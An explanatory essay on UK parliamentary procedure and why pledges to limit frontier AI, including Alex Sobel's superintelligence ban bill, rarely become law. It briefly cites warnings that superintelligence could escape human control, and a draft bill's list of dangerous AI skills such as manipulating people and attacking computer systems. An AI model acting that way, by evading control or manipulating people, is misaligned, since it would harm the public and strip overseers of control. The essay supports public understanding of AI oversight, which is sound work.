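# Why legislators' support for limits on AI rarely becomes law

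## From a legislator's pledge to a binding law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and several are openly working towards superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all tasks. Many AI scientists and some of the companies' chief executives have warned that superintelligence could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Legislators in several countries have responded by signing statements and letters and introducing bills that would limit what the companies may build. No national legislature is known to have passed a law that halts, caps or forbids the building of more capable AI.

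The United Kingdom shows the gap between legislators' support and binding law. More than 100 UK lawmakers had backed binding rules on frontier AI by 9 December 2025 (Hersey, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*, 2025), and more than 125 had by late July 2026 (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, 2026). The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Labour MP Alex Sobel quoted that promise back at his own government in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), and blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister answered that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial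 Intelligence*, 2026).

### What the signers agreed to

The names come from a campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit that began briefing UK lawmakers in late 2024. Supporters sign its four-sentence *Campaign Statement*. The *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

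Read strictly, the statement commits a signer to little. The extinction sentence describes what other people have said. The signer personally endorses the security warning and the call for regulation, but does not promise to vote for any particular bill, introduce one, or defy a party leader over it. The statement sets no deadline, and "binding regulation" could mean a ban or compulsory safety tests. ControlAI wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, but a member of parliament could sign the statement and oppose a ban without contradiction.

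A pledge here means a legislator's public statement of support, which has no legal effect. Political scientists call it position-taking when a politician states a view for the political value of stating it, whether or not a law follows. Some signers surely want the law badly, but a signature alone doesn't distinguish them from colleagues who were happy to agree with a visitor. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting with ControlAI. This favourable assessment was written by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

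The signers also have very different powers. Of the 125 on 5 May 2026, lgonza counts 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two Houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The MPs can vote in the House of Commons, but only about one MP in fourteen had signed, which may explain part of the gap between pledge and law. The signers in the Lords, who include the bishops of Oxford and Hereford, belong to an unelected House that can amend and delay most bills but usually cannot stop one that the Commons is determined to pass. The devolved members cannot vote on Acts of the UK Parliament, but they can raise the subject at home, as the Scottish signer Emma Roddick did with a motion on the dangers of AI (*S6M-13331*).

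### Pause, compute cap and ban

The statement mentions none of the three stronger measures that dominate the wider debate, and people often run them together.

A pause is a legal halt to training more capable AI, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the United States that contains a conditional pause. According to their summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced development would stop until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This pause would last as long as the regulator takes to set up, so slow funding from Congress would lengthen it.

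A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. An inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips and the hours they run, without having to judge how capable the finished model is. The drawback is that training methods improve, so a fixed cap allows more capable models each year.

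Caps on computing power are easy to confuse with thresholds and with monitoring. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties but may continue. ControlAI's draft law for the UK, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would require designated suppliers of computing power to keep a register of who receives it and how much. The register would let a government see who was training what, but it would set no maximum.

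A superintelligence ban forbids a kind of system, regardless of how much computation went into it, and has no built-in end date. Its reach therefore depends on how it defines that system. ControlAI's draft covers an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sanders and Casar's definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but also any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The American wording would cover much less capable systems. It could include an AI that equalled people at most office work but had no ability to resist a police force, while the British wording could exclude it.

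### From signature to statute

Support for any of these measures can take a number of forms, and each step up needs the agreement of more people.

A letter goes a step further than a pledge because it is addressed to a named decision-maker and can make a more specific request. On 11 September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back a ban on superintelligence and to pursue a treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but the government declined. The signers included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter puts them on record for a ban in a way that ControlAI's statement does not do for its signers.

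A motion is a proposal that a member asks a chamber to adopt. Most motions on policy express an opinion without changing the law, and many never reach a vote. In the Commons, the easiest kind to table is the early day motion, which has no date set for debate and which other MPs can sign. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence chatbots* (2026), an early day motion signed by 39 MPs, expresses concern that chatbots need not keep reminding users that they are not human. Other motions exist only to get a subject discussed. On 10 December 2025, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed moved "That this House has considered AI safety" in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs cannot call a vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

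A committee report carries more weight, because a cross-party group has taken evidence and agreed on a text. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called in September 2026 for a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain. Ministers normally reply to such a report, but they do not have to do what it recommends.

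To introduce a bill, supporters have to write legal text. Sobel signed ControlAI's statement, announced in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that he would table a bill, and then introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. However, a bill can be introduced without a majority, so its introduction does not show whether one exists.

A bill that passes one chamber, whether by winning a majority or by meeting no objection strong enough to stop it, can still fail to become law. In May 2024 the House of Lords passed an AI bill by Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, which would have created an AI authority to coordinate regulators. The Commons had not debated it when Parliament closed for the general election.

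A bill becomes an Act once both chambers have passed it and the head of state has formally approved it. Even then, the Act may only give ministers a power to use later. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an exchange in which a minister told the Commons that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots within its scope. Until ministers use that power, chatbot companies' duties under the Act do not change.

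An Act can become law long before people must obey its rules. The EU's AI Act formally entered into force in August 2024, but its first prohibitions applied only from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. In the UK, many sections of an Act take effect only when a minister signs an order bringing them into force.

### How a bill moves in London and Washington

In the UK Parliament a member introduces a bill at first reading, which is a formality. At second reading the House debates the principle and may vote on it. A committee then goes through the text clause by clause, the whole House considers further changes at report stage, and third reading is the final vote. The other House repeats the process. If the second House changes the text, the bill passes back and forth until both Houses agree. The bill becomes an Act when the monarch gives Royal Assent.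 The process can be quick. UK Parliament's records show that one bill began in the Commons on 10 September 2025, had its second reading five weeks later, cleared committee and third reading there on one day in November, went through the Lords by 19 January, and became law on 12 February 2026.

In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. A committee may hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it on, or do nothing. If the committee sends the bill on, the full chamber can debate and vote on it. The other chamber must also pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

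Bills go through similar stages on paper in Britain and the United States, but the two systems differ in who pushes them through. In Britain, the party with the most seats in the Commons usually forms the government, and ministers keep their seats in Parliament. They decide how the Commons spends most of its time and can normally count on their own party's votes, so a bill that ministers want usually passes. American presidents are elected separately from Congress, have no seat there, cannot introduce a bill, and often face a chamber controlled by the other party. A campaign that persuades the prime minister has therefore nearly won, while one that persuades the president still has to win over both chambers of Congress.

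Two British climate campaigns in lgonza's comparison support this. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, gathered 412 MPs' signatures on an early day motion. The government took up the idea, a climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech (the government's annual list of planned laws) 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Zero Hour, a campaign that began in 2020, has signed up 192 MPs and 54 peers for its Climate and Nature Bill, far more than ControlAI has, but no government has adopted the bill. The Big Ask's larger numbers probably mattered too, since 412 MPs was almost two-thirds of the Commons. Still, the signatures helped to persuade the people who could make the law and did not make it themselves.

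ControlAI has mostly lobbied peers and backbenchers, the members of parliament who hold no ministerial or party front-bench post, while AI companies and their allies have gone to ministers. From government transparency records for late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry or pro-AI organisations and about one with ControlAI. These figures overstate the imbalance a little, because they leave out ControlAI's 160 or more meetings with parliamentarians and its briefing of the prime minister's office, and because meeting businesses is part of a minister's job. They still suggest that industry and its allies have had more access to the people who choose the government's bills.

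### Four ways a proposal dies

A bill that passes the legislature can still be vetoed. This is almost entirely an American risk, since no British monarch has refused Royal Assent since 1708. The best-known AI case involved a state bill, California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and be able to shut those models down.

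Other proposals reach a vote and lose. In 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly for an amendment by Baroness Kidron, who signed ControlAI's statement, to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. The Commons rejected the idea each time, and the bill became law without it. Unlike proposals that never reach a vote, those that are voted down leave a record of who voted which way.

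A proposal can also become an Act and still have no effect, because ministers never bring it into force or nobody enforces it. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 required pornography websites to check their users' ages. The government postponed the requirement, then abandoned it in 2019, although it remained in the Act. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way, and would be more likely to if only a few officials had the technical skill to tell when a company was breaking it.

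Most proposals are never scheduled for debate. Lord Holmes reintroduced his AI bill in the Lords on 4 March 2025, and the page for UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows no stage after that day. The bill lapsed when the session of Parliament ended, without anyone voting against it or having to explain why it should fail. In a June 2026 Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Holmes was again asking for an "AI regulation Bill now".

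## Private members' bills in the UK Parliament

Lord Holmes's AI bill was a private member's bill, meaning that a member of either House who was not a minister introduced it. Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Bill is another. Any backbencher can introduce one, so it is the obvious tool for legislators who want a law that the government does not. According to PoliticsHome, only between 3 and 6 per cent of these bills became law in most sessions from 1997 to 2015, and the highest rate was 13 per cent. By contrast, according to Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament*, every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading, the stage where most backbench bills get stuck.

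### Thirteen Fridays

Under Standing Order 14, one of the written rules of the House of Commons, "government business shall have precedence at every sitting", with a few exceptions. Opposition parties choose the subject on 20 days in each session, a committee of backbenchers chooses it on some others, and private members' bills come first on 13 Fridays. The opposition and backbench days mostly produce debates and statements of opinion, so the Fridays are the only regular time when the Commons can make a law that ministers have not proposed.

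The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, estimates that those Fridays provide about 65 hours in total. Members introduced 192 private members' bills in the 2019–21 session, so an equal share of 65 hours would have given each bill about 20 minutes for all its stages in the Commons. The second reading of a controversial bill can easily take up a whole Friday. Most MPs also go home to their constituencies on Fridays, so a bill's supporters have to persuade colleagues to give up other work for it.

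Ministers can relax this limit by proposing extra Fridays, which the House will normally agree to, or by giving a favoured bill government time on another day. Backbenchers who introduce a bill on AI therefore depend on ministers for extra time, and ministers are usually the people they are trying to push.

### The ballot, the ten minute rule and presentation

An MP can introduce one of these bills in three ways, and the choice matters a great deal.

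The best route for a private member's bill is the ballot, a prize draw near the start of each session. The 20 winners get priority on the first seven Fridays set aside for these bills. In 2019, 395 MPs entered, so each had roughly a one in twenty chance of winning. MPs can enter without a draft or a topic, so campaign groups write to the winners offering ready-made bills. Only the top seven winners can be first on the list for a Friday. The other 13 depend on an earlier debate finishing quickly.

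Under the ten minute rule, an MP may speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new bill, usually on a Tuesday or Wednesday, and one opponent may reply for as long. The House then decides whether the MP may introduce it. This happens before the main business of the day, when many MPs and journalists are present. A vote for the bill at this stage only allows the MP to introduce it, so MPs who want to hear more can support it without agreeing to anything in it. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* describes such bills as often being a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed".

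Presentation is the simplest way to introduce a private member's bill. The MP gives notice and a clerk reads out the title, with no speech or vote. The MP does not need a full text on the day, either for a presentation bill or for a ten minute rule bill. The Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022) explains that a ten minute rule bill can go no further unless its sponsor has it printed before second reading, but a sponsor who only wants publicity may not do so.

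The Institute for Government, a London think tank, tracked 2,516 private members' bills from the 2010–12 session to the 2023–24 session. Three-quarters of those that became law came from the Commons ballot. Only five began under the ten minute rule and five in the House of Lords. In the 2019–21 session, 7 of the 20 ballot bills became law and none of the other 172 did. PoliticsHome counts some 1,800 presentation and ten minute rule bills since 1988, of which 16, or less than 1 per cent, became law.

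These figures probably overstate the ballot's own effect. Ballot winners can pick up a "handout" bill, a small measure that a government department wants and has already drafted. The Labour MP Alan Campbell (2016), who became the government's chief whip in 2024, wrote that ministers give these to "a compliant backbencher" and then help the bills through. A ballot place gives an MP time, but many of the bills that succeed also have government support.

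### What happens at 2.30 pm

A private member's bill joins the list for the Friday its sponsor names for second reading. Ballot bills go first on the early Fridays. From the eighth Friday onwards, according to the Hansard Society, the bills that have got furthest go first and second readings come last, so a bill still waiting for its first debate falls further behind as other bills advance.

The Commons normally sets a time by which each stage of a government bill must end. It sets no such limits for private members' bills, so debate on them can run for as long as MPs wish to speak. According to Hansard Society guidance, this means only the first bill of the day is sure of a debate. Opponents can use up the time with long speeches on the bill they dislike or on an uncontroversial one ahead of it.

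If an MP is still speaking when business stops at 2.30 pm, the House does not vote, and the bill can proceed only if there is time on a later Friday. MPs call this talking a bill out, and ministers do it too. In October 2016 a justice minister, Sam Gyimah, talked out a bill to pardon men convicted under old laws against homosexuality.

Supporters can try to prevent this by moving the closure, a motion to end the debate and vote at once. Under Standing Order 37, the closure needs a majority and at least 100 votes in favour, so a vote of 99 to nil would fail. The Conservative MP Philip Hollobone defended this rule in a debate (Parallel Parliament's *Private Members’ Bills Debate* (2016)), arguing that only 13 of the year's 52 Fridays go to these bills and that 100 out of 650 MPs is not much to ask of people making the law of the land. He has a point about the effort involved, but only supporters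 who turn up are counted, so a bill that 400 MPs would vote for can fail because 301 of them are in their constituencies.

After 2.30pm a clerk reads out the titles of the bills that the House did not reach. Any of them can have a second reading immediately, without debate, unless a single MP shouts "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) reproduces the record of a day when MPs objected to bills on regulatory impact assessments, abusive lawsuits meant to silence critics, and ticket sales. Each was postponed to another Friday. Westminster Brief's *Business without Debate* (2025) records that MPs did the same a week later to a bill on hospice funding, among others. The official report attributes the shouts to "Hon. Members" without naming them. Government whips, the MPs who organise their party's votes, often object when ministers dislike a bill.

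The rule exists for a decent reason: without it, a handful of MPs who stayed until Friday afternoon could approve the principle of a criminal law that nobody had discussed. But it means that a bill low on the list needs the consent of every MP in the room, including the government's whip, while a bill that gets a debate needs only a majority.

### Money, the Lords and the end of the session

A second reading greatly improves a bill's chances of becoming law. The Institute for Government found that more than half of the bills that received a second reading and a committee date between 2010 and 2024 became law.

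Ministers have a further veto at this point. If a bill would lead to new public spending, the committee cannot deal with the parts that spend money until the Commons passes a money resolution, and only a minister can propose one. In September 2014 MPs voted by 306 to 231 for the Affordable Homes Bill, introduced by the Liberal Democrat Andrew George. His party was then in coalition with the Conservatives, who disliked the bill. The government never proposed a money resolution, and the bill went no further.

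These bills usually face fewer obstacles in the House of Lords than in the Commons. Only 15 that had secured a second reading fell in the second House during the period the Institute for Government covered. The Lords has no 2.30 cut-off like the one in the Commons, and the Hansard Society notes that peers do not generally talk bills out.

An unfinished bill lapses when the session ends, normally after about a year, but ministers can ask the Commons to carry a government bill over into the next session. One such bill had its second reading on 9 December 2025, and MPs agreed that day to carry it over. Ministers reintroduced it on 14 May 2026, and it had its second reading in the Lords on 7 July (UK Parliament). A private member's bill cannot be carried over, so its sponsor has to start again from first reading and may have to enter the ballot again.

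### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill

Sobel used the ten minute rule on 8 September 2026. His motion came after Treasury questions, an urgent question on the Falkland Islands and two ministerial statements, and before the government's Health Bill. He told MPs that superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" (the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

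ControlAI had drafted the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The draft defines superintelligence fairly narrowly, but its offences reach much further. It would be a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or to act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of doing so. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved any of four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and designing or obtaining dangerous technology, in each case with little or no real human direction. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

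The draft would also ban companies from setting out to have AI systems do a substantial part of AI research without a person approving the aims and methods at each important stage. This ban would apply whatever the research led to. Individuals who broke it, or the main ban, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the models destroyed. Ministers would have to tell developers which precautions to take, publish their reasoning, and review it at least every six months. The government would also have to work for an international ban.

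The bill is a much more serious attempt at a law than many ten minute rule bills, but it still needs work. The section on fines for ignoring the precautions refers to an offence in section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). A committee could easily correct that. It would be harder to decide which improvements in, say, an AI's skill at finding security holes count as "material", since many companies want that skill for defence. Enforcing the ban would also cost public money, so the bill would almost certainly need a money resolution and a minister willing to move one.

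No minister would back the bill. On the day of Sobel's speech, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not think the bill was the "right approach", though it was considering narrower measures on national security risks. The letter to Andy Burnham followed three days later, with signers including the Labour left-winger John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, the former first minister of Northern Ireland Arlene Foster, and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. They wanted Burnham to build "a coalition of the willing" against superintelligence, as Stan recounts, but the government still declined to support the bill.

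The letter was a sensible tactic, because the prime minister could have solved every procedural problem the bill had. The more than 70 people who signed the letter could not have done so by themselves. Some were peers, who cannot vote in the Commons, and even if all of them had been MPs and had turned up on a Friday, they would have been well short of the 100 votes needed to end a debate.

Sobel's bill was due for second reading on Friday 13 November. In late October, UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 bills. The first five were from Liberal Democrat and Labour MPs, starting with a housing and planning bill from the MP for St Ives. The next five were from Sir Christopher Chope, the Conservative MP for Christchurch, and the eleventh was a freedom of information bill from a Green MP.

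The bill almost certainly got no debate that day. All 13 of Chope's bills on the November list, including the five ahead of Sobel's, were again awaiting a second reading on UK Parliament's list for Friday 4 December. If the House had reached Sobel's bill, which was twelfth, it would probably have settled at least one of those five first. The Artificial Superintelligence Bill is not among the 28 on the December list. Sobel can name another Friday, but he would face the same queue and the same objection, and his bill will lapse at the end of the session unless ministers change their minds.

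### Lord Holmes's two attempts

Lord Holmes asked for much less than Sobel. His short bill had no ban and no limit on computing power. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would have created the AI authority, set out principles for regulators, and provided for "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. It would also have required companies using AI to appoint an AI responsible officer, and set rules on labelling and on the use of other people's copyright material.

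The bill moved smoothly through the Lords. Holmes won a place in the Lords' ballot and introduced it on 22 November 2023. Peers gave it a second reading on 22 March 2024 and agreed on 24 April to skip the committee stage, which they do when nobody has amendments to discuss. They passed it on 10 May, seven weeks after its first debate (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*).

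The general election ended the bill's progress, but its prospects were already poor. A bill from the Lords needs an MP to take it up in the Commons, where it waits for debating time on Fridays without the priority that ballot bills have on the early Fridays. The Conservative government of the time also preferred to leave AI to existing regulators.

Holmes made his second attempt about eight months into a session, and the bill never got past first reading in the Lords. Peers take ballot bills first, so a bill introduced mid-session starts at a disadvantage. Labour was by then in power with a manifesto promise on AI, but that promise gave ministers no reason to spend time on a Conservative peer's version of it.

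Holmes's bill was much less ambitious than Sobel's, so it should have done better in the Commons if private members' bills on AI failed mainly because they asked for too much. It didn't get a hearing there. This is weak evidence, since it is a single bill and an election cut it off, but it suggests that making a bill milder does not help much without a minister's support.

### Bills that got through

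Most successful private members' bills are modest. UK Parliament lists measures on drainage rates and on the Corporation of the Sons of the Clergy Charities among the successes of 1957–58. But backbenchers have also used these bills to pass some of the biggest social reforms in modern British history, which is evidence that the route is not hopeless.

David Steel, a Liberal MP who had drawn third place in the ballot, introduced the bill that became the Abortion Act 1967. The Commons approved it at second reading by 223 votes to 29. Opponents then tried to use up the time at report stage, a tactic still used today. The Labour government was officially neutral, but its home secretary, Roy Jenkins, wanted reform, and the government gave the bill extra time, including an all-night sitting in July 1967. The bill passed its third reading the next morning by 167 votes to 83.

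The Sexual Offences Act 1967, which partly legalised sex between men in England and Wales, is closer to Sobel's case. The Labour MP Leo Abse introduced it under the ten minute rule in July 1966, when the House voted 244 to 100 to allow its introduction. That vote did not give the bill any debating time, but the government later did, again while claiming to be neutral. Sydney Silverman's bill to end hanging for murder had similarly become law in 1965 after the government promised time for a free vote, in which parties do not tell their MPs how to vote.

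Ministers need not sponsor or endorse a private member's bill, but they must give it enough parliamentary time, and they usually lend it official drafters. In the 1960s, such bills let the law on abortion, homosexuality and hanging change without making the changes government policy, which suited ministers because these issues divided their own party and many voters. A superintelligence ban does not fit that pattern very well, because MPs do not generally regard it as a matter of private conscience, and it would directly affect industry and foreign relations, which governments like to run themselves.

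The assisted dying bill shows that a private member's bill can fail against determined opposition even when the government is neutral. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, came first in the 2024 ballot and proposed to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose to end their lives. The government took no side. The Commons backed the bill at second reading in November 2024 and passed it in June 2025 by 23 votes. In the Lords, peers put down more than a thousand amendments. In January 2026 one peer objected to a late Friday sitting because members from outside the south-east of England would have to stay over until Saturday (Parallel Parliament's *Friday 23rd January 2026* (2026)). The session ended before the Lords had finished considering the bill.

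Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, introduced an almost identical bill on 17 June 2026. Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can sometimes overrule the Lords by passing the same bill in two successive sessions, so passing it again might have allowed it to become law without the Lords' consent. MPs debated it for four hours on 11 September and rejected it by 286 votes to 270 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*, 2026). Nine opponents switching sides would have reversed the result. Janet Daby, who had supported the earlier bill, explained that she had never been "entirely comfortable" with her position and had had nightmares about it.

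MPs debated the bill and voted it down, so that last defeat cannot be blamed on Friday procedure. Procedure did matter earlier, because the delay in the Lords gave MPs another year to change their minds, and enough of them did. Supporters of an AI ban probably cannot rely on a majority lasting from one year to the next, even when it has already voted for a bill twice.

The Biological Weapons Act 1974 resembles ControlAI's draft in banning a dangerous technology, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment, but it put into effect something ministers had already agreed to. The Act forbids anyone to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. Britain had helped to write the international convention against these weapons and signed it in April 1972, but the government needed a domestic law before it could ratify the convention, which it did in March 1975. Whether a minister or a backbencher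 introduced the Act therefore matters little for this comparison. Sobel's bill would instead use a domestic ban to push reluctant ministers towards a treaty.

### What a bill can do without passing

Defenders of private members' bills usually admit that most will fail, but value them for other reasons. Sobel seems to share this view. He wrote in PoliticsHome that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

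Some of that happened. Sobel got his ten minutes in the chamber, and the government had to answer publicly, which it can avoid until someone makes a definite proposal. The same day, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) in TIME covered the British bill and its American counterpart. The bill's text also gave the letter's signers something specific to ask for.

A failed bill can also lead the government to pass its own. In June 2018 Chope shouted "Object" to block the Liberal Democrat Wera Hobhouse's bill against upskirting, which is taking photographs under someone's clothes without consent. After a public outcry, ministers introduced their own version within a week, and it became law the following February. The pardons in the bill that Gyimah talked out in 2016 became law the next year through the government's Policing and Crime Act, in a form that ministers preferred.

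In both cases the government already agreed with the aim and disagreed, at most, about the method. It does not yet agree with the aim of banning superintelligence, but it has promised to look at narrower national security measures, so one of the bill's smaller ideas, such as the register of computing power, could still appear in a government bill.

Critics reply that a system which mostly produces publicity misleads the people who campaign for these bills. Reformers, including the Commons Procedure Committee in reports between 2013 and 2016, have wanted the House to schedule debates on private members' bills in advance so that opponents cannot talk the bills out. One objection is that MPs would then have to spend time on many bills that few people want. Of the 28 bills listed for 4 December 2026, 17 were Chope's, including one to privatise the BBC. This objection does not seem strong, because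 such bills would still need a majority. Sobel's bill would very likely have lost a guaranteed vote too, but the vote would have shown which of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement were willing to vote for a ban.

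## Government bills, amendments and committee reports in the UK

A government bill doesn't have to wait for debating time on a Friday, and an MP can't block it by shouting "Object", so the easiest way to get a law on AI would be for Labour ministers to keep their manifesto promise. If they don't, members who support limits on AI can try to add rules to another government bill, delay that bill in the House of Lords, or press ministers through committees and debates.

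### What happened to Labour's promise

The manifesto pledge of June 2024 was narrow because it did not cover the many companies that only use the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would "seek to establish" suitable legislation, but its list of planned bills included none on AI. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed their AI bill, partly to align with the Trump administration.

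In public, ministers mostly declined to say when they would introduce any AI bill. One told peers on 17 November 2025 that the government could not confirm the timing, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, also gave no date in a written answer of 19 January 2026. His reason for holding back was that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Under that approach, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medicine and the financial regulators with AI in banking. The King's Speech of May 2026 again left out an AI bill.

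Peers complained about this in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called the pledge "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who had signed ControlAI's statement, asked his own side why it had dropped the policy. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, finished her speech without directly answering, and the Conservative Lord Harper pointed out that she had seven minutes left to do so. She then said that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors.

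Her answer is a reasonable argument against a single regulator for all AI, but the manifesto had not promised one. A minister could leave AI in hospitals and banks to their existing regulators and still put binding rules on a few developers. Watson objected that some dangers arise while a company is building a model, before any hospital or bank has used it, and that their regulators can do little about those dangers.

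Other peers gave ministers better arguments. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, said that companies already have a commercial reason to take safety seriously, and that red tape favours large firms that can afford compliance departments. The second point is weak against rules meant only for the largest firms. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, argued that AI is a winner-takes-all field in which a country that restricts itself ends up at the mercy of others. His argument is harder to answer, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and British rules might do more to keep them out of Britain than to change how they build their models.

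Ministers sounded more open to legislation after Labour changed prime minister that summer. A minister told peers on 16 July that "we will legislate where we need to", according to Westminster Brief. By October Narayan had a seat at cabinet, and Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but said the government would not "look to law alone". He did not name a date or describe a bill. Courts do not enforce manifesto promises, so, short of a general election, Labour's own MPs are best placed to punish ministers for breaking this one.

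### Why a signature costs less than a vote

A Labour MP can complain about the missing bill fairly safely, but voting against the government is riskier. Each week the whips send their party's MPs a list of coming votes, underlining three times those on which they expect everyone to attend and vote with the party. Many rebels receive only a reprimand, but the party can also "withdraw the whip", suspending an MP from its group in Parliament. The MP then sits as an independent and cannot stand for the party at the next election unless it takes them back. Labour suspended seven MPs in July 2024 for backing an opposition amendment against the two-child limit on benefits, and another four in July 2025 after repeated rebellions.

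Most MPs never come close to suspension, so the prospect of a job probably matters more to them. The prime minister appoints ministers, mostly from the party's MPs, and the law allows up to 95 ministers to sit and vote in the Commons. Dozens of other MPs work as unpaid aides to ministers, often hoping for a post of their own. By convention, ministers and aides must vote with the government or resign, a rule that applies to perhaps a third of Labour's 400 or so MPs. Many of the rest would like to join them and know that the whips track who has been loyal.

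A Labour MP can sign ControlAI's statement without defying the party. The whips do not issue instructions on campaign statements, and signing is easy to present as loyalty because the MP is asking the party to carry out its own manifesto. Voting for a backbencher's AI amendment against the whips' instructions would put the same MP on record as defying the party.

The 2025 bill to cut disability benefits gives some idea of how many signers would vote against the government. More than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment that would have stopped the bill. Ministers made large concessions because there were enough signers to threaten a defeat, and 49 Labour MPs then voted against the bill. The concessions explain much of the drop, so it does not show that most signers were bluffing. Labour had won the 2024 election with a majority of more than 170, so a defeat needed over 80 of its MPs to vote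 with a united opposition. ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs of all parties on its list in May 2026, and ministers could ignore a rebellion of that size.

### The kill switch amendment

Sobel first tried to put limits on AI into law some months before he introduced his own bill, by proposing an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill updates the security rules for services such as energy, health and drinking water and extends them to data centres. Because it was a government bill, his amendment did not have to wait in the Friday queue for private members' bills. However, an amendment must fall within the subject of the bill it changes, so he almost certainly could not have used a cyber-security bill to ban superintelligence, and he proposed an emergency power to switch AI off instead.

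*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let the minister order a data centre, or an AI system running in it, to shut down. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised the security or operation of important computer systems, that the AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". The amendment defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

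Data centres would have to install the equipment to obey such an order and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order, and operators whose premises or systems the government had closed by force could go to the High Court, which could award compensation. All of this depended on later regulations. The clause said only that they "may" create the power, so a government that disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and never made them.

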